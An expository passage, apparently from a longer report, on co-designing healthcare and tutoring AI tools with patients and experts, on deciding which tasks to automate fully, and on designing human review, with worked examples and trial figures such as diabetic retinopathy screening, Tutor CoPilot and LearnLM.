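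Finally, the product changes after people have approved it. P&P Care ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that newer models have overtaken. A hospital that moves the same instructions to a newer model will get different replies, some better and some worse, and the people who agreed to the old behaviour will not know unless somebody checks.

### Methods that give people something to react to

Participants benefit from some preparation before they use a prototype. *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration* (2026), a study of creative professionals, used cards that each showed one thing generative AI can do, along with worked examples. Participants who were new to the technology could then suggest realistic uses for it. The same cards should work with nurses or teachers, though the study did not test them with either group.

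Trying a working model matters more. In early 2024 OpenAI held 19 workshops over 15 weeks in which nine mental health experts wrote rules for how a chatbot should respond to distress. Feng, Kuo and colleagues observed in *PolicyPad* (2025) that the experts never saw a model follow their rules, so they could not tell whether a rule worked or did harm. One expert warned that a sensible-looking rule might have "an unanticipated consequence you don't realize".

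The researchers then built PolicyPad, a shared document in which a group writes rules while each member tests them on a live model at the side of the screen. They tried it with 22 mental health and legal experts in eight groups, comparing it with a simpler version that had the same live model but no library of example conversations or checklist for judging the rules. Of the rules written with the full version, 52% contained something not found in OpenAI's or Anthropic's published rules or in an earlier set from legal experts, compared with 18% for the simpler version. Other experts rated the two sets of rules as equally important and agreeable, so the examples and checklist seem to have broadened the range of ideas without improving individual rules. Many of the new rules specified when the chatbot should send someone to a human professional.

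The same approach suits a small project. *Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)* describes a four-session co-design process for a tool for people recovering from addiction. Five co-designers from treatment clinics had a working prototype throughout.

Simulated patients let a team test far more conversations than volunteers could hold. P&P Care's team wrote 1,200 patient profiles, had five doctors check them, and made the simulated patients hesitate and describe symptoms vaguely, as residents had done in the workshops. Simulations can still overstate a tool's benefits. P&P Care's lessons raised health awareness by 1.25 points among simulated patients and by 0.61 among real ones. After seeing the real residents' results, the team had to increase its planned number of participants from 1,200 to 2,000.

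Participants can also write the tests. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) interviewed five Indian health organisations about what people ask and what makes a good answer. They then paid 15 native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam to write 810 questions. One question is whether papaya leaves really help with dengue. Another is from a woman who had a caesarean six years ago and now hopes for a normal birth. Exam-style medical tests rarely include questions like these, which mention a relative, a belief and a symptom together.

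A group of 23 native speakers marked the models' answers "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. Ordinary users are good judges of clarity, but a clinician should mark accuracy. The question writers were aged 19 to 36 and used chatbots regularly, so older people's questions are probably missing.

### From a remark to a pass mark

A remark in a workshop changes a tool only if somebody translates it several times, and each translation can lose the point. Suppose the hospital from the previous section, which is considering text messages for heart-failure patients, holds its first design session and a carer says, "He'll text back that he's fine. He said he was fine the morning we called the ambulance."

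| Step | What the team writes down |
|---|---|
| Remark | The carer's words, as spoken, with her role and the date |
| Requirement | A general reassurance does not count as an answer about symptoms |
| Rule in the prompt | If a reply says nothing specific, ask one question about a symptom, such as whether he needed extra pillows to breathe last night. Do not tell him he is doing well |
| Yes/no checks | Did the tool ask exactly one question? Was it about a specific symptom? Did it avoid reassuring him? |
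| Test cases | 60 vague replies written by patients and carers in English and Spanish, and 20 detailed ones that need no follow-up |
| Pass mark | At least 57 of the 60 vague replies pass all three checks, and at least 18 of the 20 detailed ones get no needless question |
| Owner | The heart-failure nurse lead, who sees the results after every change to the prompt or the model |

The requirement is the step most worth checking with the carer herself, because a developer could easily misread her remark as a request for a daily phone call to the family or for a friendlier tone. Reading the requirement back to her takes a minute.

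The idea of splitting the rule into yes/no checks comes from Louie and colleagues. Counsellors in their study praised, criticised or rewrote a reply, and a language model turned the comment into a general rule. Another program broke each rule into short questions, decided whether each applied to the conversation, and rewrote any reply that failed. Judges thought this program followed the rules better than a version without corrections in 35% of cases, and worse in 5%. The program checks whether a rule applies because GPT-4 had been using rules in the wrong place, for instance by responding hesitantly to encouragement that nobody had given. The 20 detailed replies in the table guard against the same fault, because without them a tool that asked every patient about pillows every day would pass.

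Some needs differ between readers, and a design team should not turn these into one rule for everybody. In *Tailoring Discharge Summaries to Health Care Providers' Needs* (2026), Deschepper, Rogge and colleagues used a workshop with several professions at Ghent University Hospital to write individual prompts, so that an AI summary of the same discharge letter could suit the person reading it.

Teams set pass marks in different ways. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for patient-facing health chatbots, scores conversations from 1 to 5 on 102 clinician-reviewed criteria and passes anything at 3 or above. P&P Care's panel of five experts and two residents sent the prompts back for rework whenever a score fell below 4. An average is a poor pass mark for anything dangerous, because high scores for many polite conversations can hide one in which the chatbot misses a heart attack. Such cases need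 a separate test that allows no failures.

A tool that passes 60 different cases out of 60 could still have a true failure rate of about 5%, and ruling out a rate of 1% with similar confidence takes about 300 cases. The hospital should therefore not rely on the prompt for the most urgent messages. Ordinary software can send any text that mentions chest pain straight to a nurse, regardless of the language model's output.

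Hamna and colleagues compared two language models, used as automated judges, with their human markers. The judges agreed moderately with each other (a correlation of about 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none) but hardly at all with the people (about 0.13), and they gave nearly everything high marks. An automated judge can rerun hundreds of cases overnight after a model update, but people need to mark a sample of the same cases first, and the team should use the judge only for the checks where its marks match theirs.

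### Clinicians and AI agents building a prediction tool

Clinicians can shape prediction tools, which involve no conversation, in much the same way. HACHI, a framework from Feng, Kothari and colleagues, pairs a small clinical team with an AI agent, here a language model that can also run statistical software. The agent reads thousands of clinical notes and proposes yes/no questions, such as whether the patient lost consciousness. It keeps the handful that predict the outcome best and combines them into a simple score. The team then reviews the questions and the errors, rewrites the agent's instructions in plain English, and starts another round.

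One team used it to predict which children with a head injury have a traumatic brain injury, so that fewer of them need a CT scan. It consisted of an emergency paediatrician, a data analyst and three data scientists. The first round gave an AUC of 0.92. (The AUC is the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen injured child above an uninjured one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

The result was suspiciously good. One question was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score of alertness, but such a mention reflects how staff write notes more than how the child is. Another was about a brain bleed, which doctors normally know about only after the scan the tool was meant to help them decide whether to order. The team found that many of these children had arrived from another hospital with a diagnosis already in their notes. It removed those cases and told the agent to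 ask only about the patient. On the cleaned data, the first model scored 0.88.

Later rounds dealt with subtler faults. In the second round, a normal alertness score appeared to raise a child's risk, which made no clinical sense, so the data scientists made the agent reject questions that shifted the risk estimate in the wrong direction. The third model looked sound until the team compared the two hospital sites and found an AUC of 0.93 at one and 0.71 at the other, which had supplied a quarter of the patients. Giving the sites equal weight raised the lower AUC to 0.86 and left the higher one unchanged.

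In a second project, on kidney injury after surgery, the reviewers noticed that the agent had used only information about the patient and not the type of operation. Correcting that raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.70. Asking for more precise definitions raised it to 0.73, though that last change made no real difference on patients from a later period.

Each round took the teams one to two hours, and three or four rounds were enough, a modest demand on a busy clinician. But the researchers tested the tools only on past records. The head-injury team also adjusted its model after seeing how it scored, so the final figures probably make it look slightly better than it is.

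The team included no parents, who could have helped decide how to balance missed injuries against unnecessary scans. At the reported setting, the final model caught 91% of injuries and correctly cleared 81% of uninjured children. PECARN, the rule emergency departments commonly use, caught 94% and cleared 56% when the researchers applied it to the same notes. Parents may well have a view on whether far fewer scans are worth missing three more of every hundred injuries.

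### How sessions go wrong

If every change that comes out of a design session concerns wording, colours or the order of screens, the participants probably joined after the important decisions had been made. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, spent 12 weeks inside a university team that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The developers drafted the scoring criteria themselves, then invited teaching experts to three 90-minute workshops to improve them. The experts made the criteria more specific, but their edits stayed small because they could not see how an edit changed the scores. One said she took a while to work out "what we were actually doing", and another wanted to see the criteria beforehand. Sending the material a week early would have given them time to understand it, and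 running the tests live in the room would have shown them the effect of their edits.

It is hard to spot when a prototype steers participants, because everyone seems content. In *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces*, Bhat, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked 14 people, mostly students, to redesign a health app with Figma Make, which turns a written description into working screens within minutes. Participants said they felt in control. Yet the three who asked for a chatbot got nearly the same one, and when one of them asked for something different, the program kept its usual layout and changed a label. People also kept features they had never requested, so it was hard to tell afterwards whose idea a feature was. Participants ranked privacy third among six values, but nobody asked the program for anything related to it, perhaps because privacy has no obvious place on a screen.

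Group members can be just as compliant with each other and with the software. Experts using PolicyPad accepted every rule that the system suggested and rarely challenged a colleague. A facilitator who sees no disagreement for an hour should consider whether the format is discouraging it. It helps to show two or three quite different versions before anyone refines one, and to record what participants asked for and what the program added. People also find it easier to disagree if each of them is asked to write down an objection before the discussion starts.

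Another problem is that developers tend to take over the experts' work when the experts get tired. The teaching experts found it tedious to read and score whole conversations, so the developers, who felt they now knew how an expert would judge, did the scoring themselves. The team also used about 130 practice dialogues collected from experts to generate 1,000 artificial ones, which nobody checked before they were used for training. Teams can spot this problem by looking at who gave each score. If only developers did, the tool no longer has expert review, even if the project plan called for it. One expert was also uneasy about handing over "all my tips and tricks" to a system that might take over part of the job. Teams should say before the first session whether they will use contributions for training and who will own the result.

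The easiest failure to prevent is leaving a finding with no one responsible for it. One of Bhat's participants talked about badges, explanations of health measures, quality indicators, a workout tracker and adaptive workout plans, but then asked the program only for the tracker. Another dropped an idea because a further request would have taken more time. In P&P Care, eight of the 12 patients cared more about living with a long-term illness than about that day's symptoms, and a trial that scored single conversations could not show whether the chatbot helped them do so.

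The heart-failure hospital can fix this by keeping a list that anyone in the group can read, with a name and a date beside every remark. At the last session, the coordinator goes through the list aloud and explains what the team changed, what it refused and why, and what is still waiting for the nurse lead. The carer who made the remark about the ambulance will be there and can point out if it is missing.

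## Deciding which tasks to automate fully

The heart-failure hospital has listed the tasks its text-message tool should do and must now decide which ones the software may do without a nurse approving or delivering the action. Automating as few as possible isn't necessarily the safest choice, because for some tasks a human check adds more mistakes than it removes, and for others requiring one means that most patients get nothing.

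The case for full automation is strongest where specialists are scarce. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, often has no symptoms early on, so everyone with diabetes needs regular checks. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that there are 589 million people with diabetes and about 233,000 ophthalmologists (eye doctors), or one for every 2,500 people with diabetes. Most of these doctors practise in rich countries, while about 80% of people with diabetes live in low- and middle-income ones. Requiring an ophthalmologist to approve every result would keep patients waiting when software could shorten the queue.

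### Eye screening with no eye doctor

In automated screening, a staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and software decides whether the patient needs a specialist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the first such system in 2018. In the trial of 900 primary care patients behind that decision, the software detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly ruled it out in 91% of the rest.

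Accuracy matters little if patients never have the exam. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 either to automated screening during a diabetes appointment or to a referral to an eye specialist and an explanation of why the exam mattered. All 81 people in the AI group had the exam, compared with 18 of 82 in the referral group within six months.

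Wolf and colleagues also report that 64% of the AI group followed through with a specialist, against 22% of the referral group, but the percentages are for different kinds of patients. The 64% is 16 of the 25 patients the software had just flagged, and the 22% is the same 18 of 82, none of whom turned out to have the disease. A retina specialist who reviewed the photographs found no missed cases but disagreed with many of the alarms. The reported specificity of 78.9% implies that about 15 of the 25 flagged patients were healthy. Those false alarms did little harm, since guidelines recommended an exam for these patients anyway.

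A rough calculation shows that access can matter more than accuracy. If 100 people with the disease behaved like the referral group, 22 would see a specialist. If the software flagged 87 of them and 64% of those attended, 56 would. But the software would wrongly clear the other 13, some of whom might then skip their next exam. The real gap could be narrower, because the calculation combines an accuracy figure for adults with attendance by a small group of young people. One of the researchers also founded the company that sells the software, which lacked FDA clearance for this age group.

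Giving patients their results sooner can also increase attendance at specialist appointments. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) describes a Rwandan trial in which software read everyone's photographs. Of the patients who needed a specialist, 51.5% attended if they were told immediately, compared with 39.6% if they waited three to five days for a human grader. Across six studies, Leigh and colleagues found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening (interval 1.18 to 3.03). They rate the evidence as low-certainty, partly because several clinics added reminders or phone calls at the same time. The gains were largest where few people had attended before, so a country with a working screening service should expect smaller ones.

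### Good results and few users

US clinics have barely adopted automated screening for diabetic retinopathy. Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, reports that only 0.09% of nearly five million patients with diabetes had the automated exam between 2021 and 2023. The yearly rate hardly changed, from 58 to 58.6 per 100,000 patients. Almost half of those who had the exam were Black, compared with about a quarter of those who had other kinds of eye imaging, so the technology seems to reach some people whom specialists miss. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) also describes higher referral rates among African American patients whom the AI had screened.

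Money explains part of the slow uptake. According to Eyes On Eyecare (2025), the national payment for an automated reading was $40.28 in 2023, and the clinic had to buy the camera and connect it to its records. Atta (2026), in *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, reports that at a clinic in Thunder Bay, Ontario, each diagnosed case cost C$620 with AI and C$1,284 with ordinary referral. The researchers modelled the referral figure instead of observing it, and took the AI fee from US Medicare. AI screening saved C$14,590 per 100 patients, of which C$14,269 was the time, travel and lost earnings of patients and their carers, and only C$321 was savings for the health system. Full automation can therefore save families money while bringing too little benefit to the clinic to justify the work of installing it.

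The choice of product matters too. Retinal Physician reports an independent test of eight systems on 201,438 screening visits in London. All eight caught at least 95.8% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, an advanced, sight-threatening stage, while human first readers caught 96.4%. But the share of healthy people they flagged ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. In England's national programme, the best system would remove 77% of visits from the human graders' queue and the worst 26%. England still plans to have people grade every positive result and a sample of the negatives.

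### Skin checks and repeat prescriptions in 2026

British hospitals are now applying the same idea to skin cancer. DERM, made by Skin Analytics, analyses close-up photographs of moles and other marks that family doctors have referred as suspicious. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* explains that the software uses a fixed algorithm and that a hospital can discharge a patient from the urgent cancer pathway if the result is benign. NICE, which advises the health service on treatments, permits this with or without a professional's review of the benign results, according to *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*. A dermatologist still reviews every lesion that DERM labels cancerous or pre-cancerous.

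In October 2026 the NHS South East region announced a rollout of AI skin cancer checks, which Skin Analytics' *NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks* (2026) calls the largest deployment of autonomous medical AI in NHS history. Evaluators have so far emphasised capacity. NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded research group in south-east England, found that dermatologists spent 42% less time reviewing images than in ordinary remote dermatology. This benefits patients who are waiting, but the safety of automatic discharge depends on how many cancers are missed, which the time saving does not measure.

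Utah's prescription pilot has moved more slowly than its publicity suggested. Seven months after the launch, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the next phase, Doctronic plans to check 10% of cases. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that five AI specialists oversee the pilot, none of them a doctor, and that the head of the state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news. Eleven board members asked the state to stop it. Utah has since set up a working group with the board, which it could easily have done before the launch.

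### When AI alone does better than AI with a person

Hundreds of experiments have compared people, AI systems and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the research of the time, which mostly involved older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 SD, but worse by 0.23 SD than whichever of the two did better alone. According to the breakdown in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), combining them gained 0.46 SD over the person alone where the person was better, but lost 0.54 SD compared with the AI alone where the AI was better. In one decision task that *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

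In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies and extract data. They combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53 SD) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35 SD). Almost none of the studies overlap with the earlier set, so the pattern is unlikely to be limited to older systems.

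These figures are the best general evidence for automating tasks fully, but they support a narrower conclusion than they seem to. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a test of the AI alone. The benchmark is also hard to beat, because the researchers pick the better performer after seeing the scores, while a hospital has to choose in advance. An average score treats all mistakes alike, even though a clinic may employ a reviewer to prevent one rare but very serious kind.

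Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Those studies may differ in other ways, so the finding is worth following up but isn't a proven rule. It does fit eye screening, in which a staff member takes the photograph, software reads it and a specialist treats the patient, without anyone second-guessing another's reading. A team deciding what to automate should therefore look for whole steps to hand over before considering having a person and a machine share one judgment.

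### The patient still has to describe the problem

Supporters of medical chatbots often quote their scores on written cases. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a 2026 trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested whether such scores carry over to ordinary users. In the trial, 1,298 British adults acted out a medical scenario at home, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out. They had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, usually a web search or their own knowledge.

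When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the comparison group. These users chose the right action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no more often than the comparison group.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, so roughly a quarter of the cases failed because users didn't give the model all the details or it misread them. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 people left out important details in their first message. The other failures came afterwards, when users saw the right suggestion, usually beside wrong ones, and left it out of their answer. When two people described nearly the same bleed around the brain, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency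 care. This weakens the argument that automation gives consistent results, which applies much better to a fixed program reading a photograph than to a chatbot.

The models in the trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and current ones would probably do better. The participants were also acting, whereas real patients know their own symptoms. But a stronger model does not guarantee that patients will describe their symptoms more fully, so developers should test a tool with users before quoting the model's performance alone. Design can narrow the gap between the model's performance alone and with users, for example by having the software lead the interview, as PreA does before specialist visits.

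Bean and colleagues also cite studies of professionals. In one, radiologists using AI were no better at reading chest X-rays than radiologists without it, and the AI alone did better than both. In another, doctors using a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and the model alone again did best. Before removing the professional because of these results, designers need to check who would collect the information, since in both studies the AI received cases already in a usable form.

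### An AI that advises the tutor

An assistive tool can help when the person is less skilled at the task than the AI but can still contribute. Tutor CoPilot, developed at Stanford University, advises people who tutor children in mathematics by text chat. When a pupil makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button to see three suggested replies, which she can edit, replace or ignore. The suggestions follow strategies that the researchers identified by asking experienced teachers to think aloud while responding to mistakes.

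Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Tutor CoPilot*, randomly gave some of 783 tutors access to the tool for about seven weeks in 2024. The pupils, 1,013 of them according to J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*, attended schools serving low-income families in the southern United States. (An abstract that Wang and colleagues posted with an October 2026 version still gives 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, but the full analysis and J-PAL agree on 783.)

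Pupils passed the short test at the end of a session 66% of the time if their tutor had the tool and 62% if not. The pass rate for pupils of lower-rated tutors rose from 56% to 65% with the tool, matching the rate for pupils of higher-rated tutors without it. Tutors with the tool asked pupils to explain their reasoning more often and gave generic praise less often.

The 4-point gain is the effect of giving tutors access to the tool, whether or not they used it. Wang and colleagues estimate that using it in a session raised the pass rate by 14 points, which implies that tutors opened it in fewer than a third of their sessions. The cost of about $20 per tutor a year covers only the fees for running the language model, not the tutors' wages. Those fees came to $1,419.66 for 388 tutors over two months. Wang and colleagues estimate that a full year with the tool would raise scores on the main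 standardised test by only about 0.024 SD. Pupils' opinions of their tutors and of mathematics did not change, and some tutors found the suggestions "too smart" for the grade. The tutoring company adopted the tool for all its sessions but had closed by January 2025.

To inform a decision about automation, the trial would also need a group of pupils who used the AI with no tutor. It shows that an AI adviser improves weak tutors, but not whether a tutor improves on the AI alone.

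Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, studied 635 pupils at a US middle school who practised mathematics with an automated program alone in the autumn. In the spring, university students joined by video as tutors, checking in on weaker pupils and helping stronger ones who asked. Among pupils near the middle of the ability range, time spent practising rose by 25%, skills mastered by 36% and growth on a standardised test by 61%. Across all pupils, test growth rose by 26%, which could be chance, and comparing spring with autumn gives weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The tutors spent only a few minutes per session with each pupil and did not approve the program's output, so they probably helped mostly by keeping children at work. Counting the program's mistakes would not measure that benefit.

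### When a human check lowers the number of errors

Whether review helps depends on three rates that a team can measure. Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Without review, the error rate is *e*. With review, it is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

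The first term is the errors that slip through, and the second is the errors that the reviewer adds. The total is lower than *e* only when

e·c > (1 − e)·w

Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases, and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors but wrongly changes 4% of the correct outputs.

| | No review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that reach the patient | 50 | 20 |
| Correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong | 0 | 38 |
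| **Total errors** | **50** | **58** |

This reviewer looks competent but still increases the total number of errors, because there are 950 correct outputs to spoil and only 50 errors to catch. At these rates, review lowers the total only if the AI is wrong more than 6.25% of the time. If the AI improved to being wrong in 1% of cases, the same reviewer would turn 10 errors into about 44. In practice *c* and *w* would change, since reviewers who see few errors tend to look less carefully, and a reviewer who approved everything would neither catch errors nor add them.

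Counting AI errors and reviewer errors equally is rarely right. If an AI error does harm *A* and a reviewer's error does harm *R*, review is worthwhile when e·c·A is greater than (1 − e)·w·R. In the example, review is worthwhile only if an AI error does more than 1.27 times the harm of a reviewer's error.

Suppose the AI's mistakes are missed cases of eye disease, with a harm of 10 each, and the reviewer's mistakes are needless appointments, with a harm of 1 each. Review then cuts total harm from 500 to 238. If the AI's mistakes are instead needless appointments and the reviewer's are wrongly dismissed cases of real disease, review raises total harm from 50 to 400. This difference is a reason to treat a tool's positive and negative results separately, as DERM's users do.

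In the Utah pilot, when the AI recommended a renewal, the first doctor agreed 91% of the time and otherwise asked for more information. A second doctor then reviewed the cases where the first had not agreed, and at least one doctor agreed with 97% of all the recommended renewals. Per 1,000 renewals, the first doctor held up 90, of which the second would have released about 60. If the second doctor was right, review stopped 30 doubtful renewals and needlessly delayed 60 sound ones. Review is then worthwhile if a doubtful renewal does more than twice the harm of a delay. Whether it does probably varies across the 191 drugs in the pilot, which include contraceptives and psychiatric medicines that patients should not run out of. The sample was small, the doctors worked with Doctronic, and no one counted errors that the first doctor approved.

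Checking selected cases is often better than checking everything. Suppose the tool in the 1,000-case example can pick out the 100 cases in which it is least reliable, and these include 30 of its 50 errors. The same reviewer, checking a tenth as many cases, would catch 18 of those errors and spoil about three correct outputs, so the total number of errors would fall to 35. This works only if the tool estimates its own reliability well, which the team must test.

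An AI can also do worse for one group of patients than it does on average. DERM's accuracy is less certain for patients with black or brown skin, so NICE requires an extra professional review for them while researchers gather more evidence. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, provided it doesn't make those patients wait longer than everyone else.

### A way to sort the tasks

A team can work through the following steps with the patients, carers and staff who took part in the design sessions.

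1. Split the tool into single actions. Nobody can decide whether to automate "supporting heart-failure patients", but they can decide about asking whether someone is breathless.
2. Write down what the person would otherwise have at the time they need it. That is often a general chatbot: surveys that Bean and colleagues cite found that one in six American adults consult one about health at least monthly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) takes the same approach when it compares the AI's access to medical records with what prescribers ordinarily have when they renew a medicine.
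3. Describe the worst plausible error and whether anyone could undo it in time. Consider acting wrongly and failing to act as separate errors.
4. Time a proper check. A teacher can check a sum in seconds, but judging whether feedback on an essay is fair takes about as long as reading the essay. If the check takes as long as the task, it is better for the professional to do the task.
5. Ask the people affected whether it matters to them that a person does it. Foresman's participants were comfortable with software that takes notes but very uncomfortable with an AI telling a patient that she has diabetes.
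6. For the actions still in doubt, measure *e*, *c* and *w* on cases with known answers, and weight the errors by harm.

The questions about severity and reversibility come before the arithmetic because a small test cannot rule out a rare disaster. For therapy tools, the law may also settle some of these questions. The heart-failure hospital's answers might look like this.

| Action | Worst plausible error | Could someone undo it in time? | What the patient has otherwise | Who acts |
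|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a medicine reminder | The text does not arrive | Usually, since one late dose seldom matters | A phone alarm | Software |
| Ask a follow-up question after a vague reply | It asks about the wrong symptom | Yes, a nurse can read the log | Nothing until the next appointment | Software, with a nurse reading a sample |
| Pass on a message that mentions chest pain | The message goes unread | No | The emergency number | Software alerts a nurse and tells the patient to call for help |
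| Answer "Can I take ibuprofen?" | The patient takes a drug that worsens heart failure | Perhaps, if someone notices within days | A general chatbot | A pharmacist approves the answer |
| Change the dose of a water tablet | Dehydration or fluid on the lungs | Not reliably | A wait for the clinic | A clinician |
| Explain that the illness is getting worse | Distress, with nobody there to respond | No | An appointment | A clinician, in person |

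The ibuprofen question is the hardest to classify. If it arrives at 11 p.m., the pharmacist is at home, and a patient who gets no reply may ask a general chatbot that does not know about his heart. The hospital can do better, but that is a low standard, since the general chatbots in Bean's trial left people no better off than a web search. Patients are likely to trust a message from their own hospital without checking further. So at night the software could send one answer that the pharmacist wrote in advance, telling heart-failure patients not to take ibuprofen before speaking to her and giving the night nurse's number.

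## Designing human review that catches errors

The heart-failure hospital can set up its pharmacist's and nurses' work so that they catch more of the errors and spoil fewer of the good answers.

Reviewers can miss most errors without realising it. Biro and colleagues (2025) showed 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one faulty reply. Yet three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

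These doctors caught only about 25% to 35% of the errors. The experiment was small, and the doctors may have been less careful than usual because no real patient was waiting for a reply. But even if they caught twice as many in practice, at least 30% of the errors would still reach patients.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time, information that the model lacks, the authority to change or stop the output, and feedback on past decisions.

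The time needed for review is easy to underestimate because reviewers have to correct drafts as well as check them. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that compared doctors' real replies with AI drafts, using 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. In one case, a doctor asked whether the patient might be pregnant and the AI draft did not, Today's Hospitalist reports. Adapting the drafts to each doctor's way of writing cut editing time by 26%, so a hospital can reduce reviewers' workload by improving the drafts as well as by hiring reviewers.

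A reviewer who sees only the draft can correct its wording and arithmetic but will struggle to notice what is missing. A pharmacist reviewing a draft reply to a patient's question about ibuprofen should therefore see the patient's medicines, recent kidney results and earlier messages beside the question.

Authority means that the reviewer can change an answer, hold it back or switch the tool off without asking a manager first. In their review of 28 reports, *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) point out that putting a nurse at the end of a process does not prove that her check was informed, timely or independent. One system in their review phones patients before a medical procedure. It may not give advice on medicines, and a registered nurse must review and sign off every call. These rules make the nurse's role clear,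 but the time saved is less clear. The developers estimated 8.9 minutes of nursing time per patient from when nurses signed the reports, and compared this with the 20 minutes nurses said the job usually took.

Reviewers often get no feedback on the errors they miss. A pharmacist who never hears that an answer she approved put someone in hospital has no reason to change how she checks. El Arab and colleagues found no study of who was held accountable for an AI error or how it was put right for the patient.

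### What tutors changed in LearnLM's messages

The LearnLM trial has an unusually complete record of reviewers at work, because the platform, Eedi, logged every draft and every change. For seven weeks in 2025, 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools practised mathematics on Eedi. When students got a question wrong, 91 of them received a written hint and the other 74 chatted with a tutor. The platform randomly assigned the tutor in each chat session to write the messages alone or to supervise LearnLM. In supervised sessions, one of 17 qualified teachers had to approve, edit or replace each of LearnLM's drafts before the student saw it.

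LearnLM wrote 3,617 drafts, and the tutors sent 74.4% of them unedited. Of the 926 edits they made, 44.3% were about pacing, as the model tended to keep questioning students who already had the right answer and wanted to move on. Another 33.6% made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% changed its tone, often by removing an emoji. Tutors also had information that the model lacked. One liked to greet a student she had already helped twice, but the model had no record of earlier sessions.

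The researchers found five factual errors. One draft included the Chinese word for "triangle", and another named the wrong answer as the student's choice. But they looked for errors only in drafts that tutors had changed, so the count leaves out any mistake that a tutor approved. A second tutor could have read 300 of the 2,691 approved drafts in about 75 minutes, assuming 15 seconds each. If she had found no errors, the error rate among approved drafts would probably have been below 1%. That would still allow up to 27 undetected errors, more than five times as many as the tutors caught.

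At the same 15 seconds per draft, checking all 3,617 drafts took about 15 hours, or three hours for each factual error. That is a poor use of time if the only purpose was to prevent wrong facts. But the tutors also made an average of one change per minute of checking, mostly to pacing, clarity and tone, and if the review was worth the time, it was mainly because of these edits.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* gives less certain evidence that students learned more. Students got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time after a session with supervised LearnLM, 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone, and 56.2% after written hints alone. The interval for the 5.5-point difference between supervised LearnLM and human tutors runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so it includes zero. No student used LearnLM without a tutor, so the trial cannot show how much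 of the result came from the tutors' edits.

Having tutors approve every message also limits how many students the tool can reach. In an informal simulation after the trial, tutors managed 41 sessions an hour with LearnLM and 35 without it. Software that needed no approval could run thousands of sessions at once. A school could keep much of the benefit by having tutors watch several conversations and step in when a student seems frustrated, but nobody tested this in the trial.

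### Good advice that clinicians ignored

In LearnLM sessions, nothing reached the student until a tutor acted, while clinicians in the Kenyan trial could ignore the AI. The trial's tool, AI Consult, reads the patient's record as the clinical officer fills it in and returns a green, yellow or red signal, where red means a critical concern.

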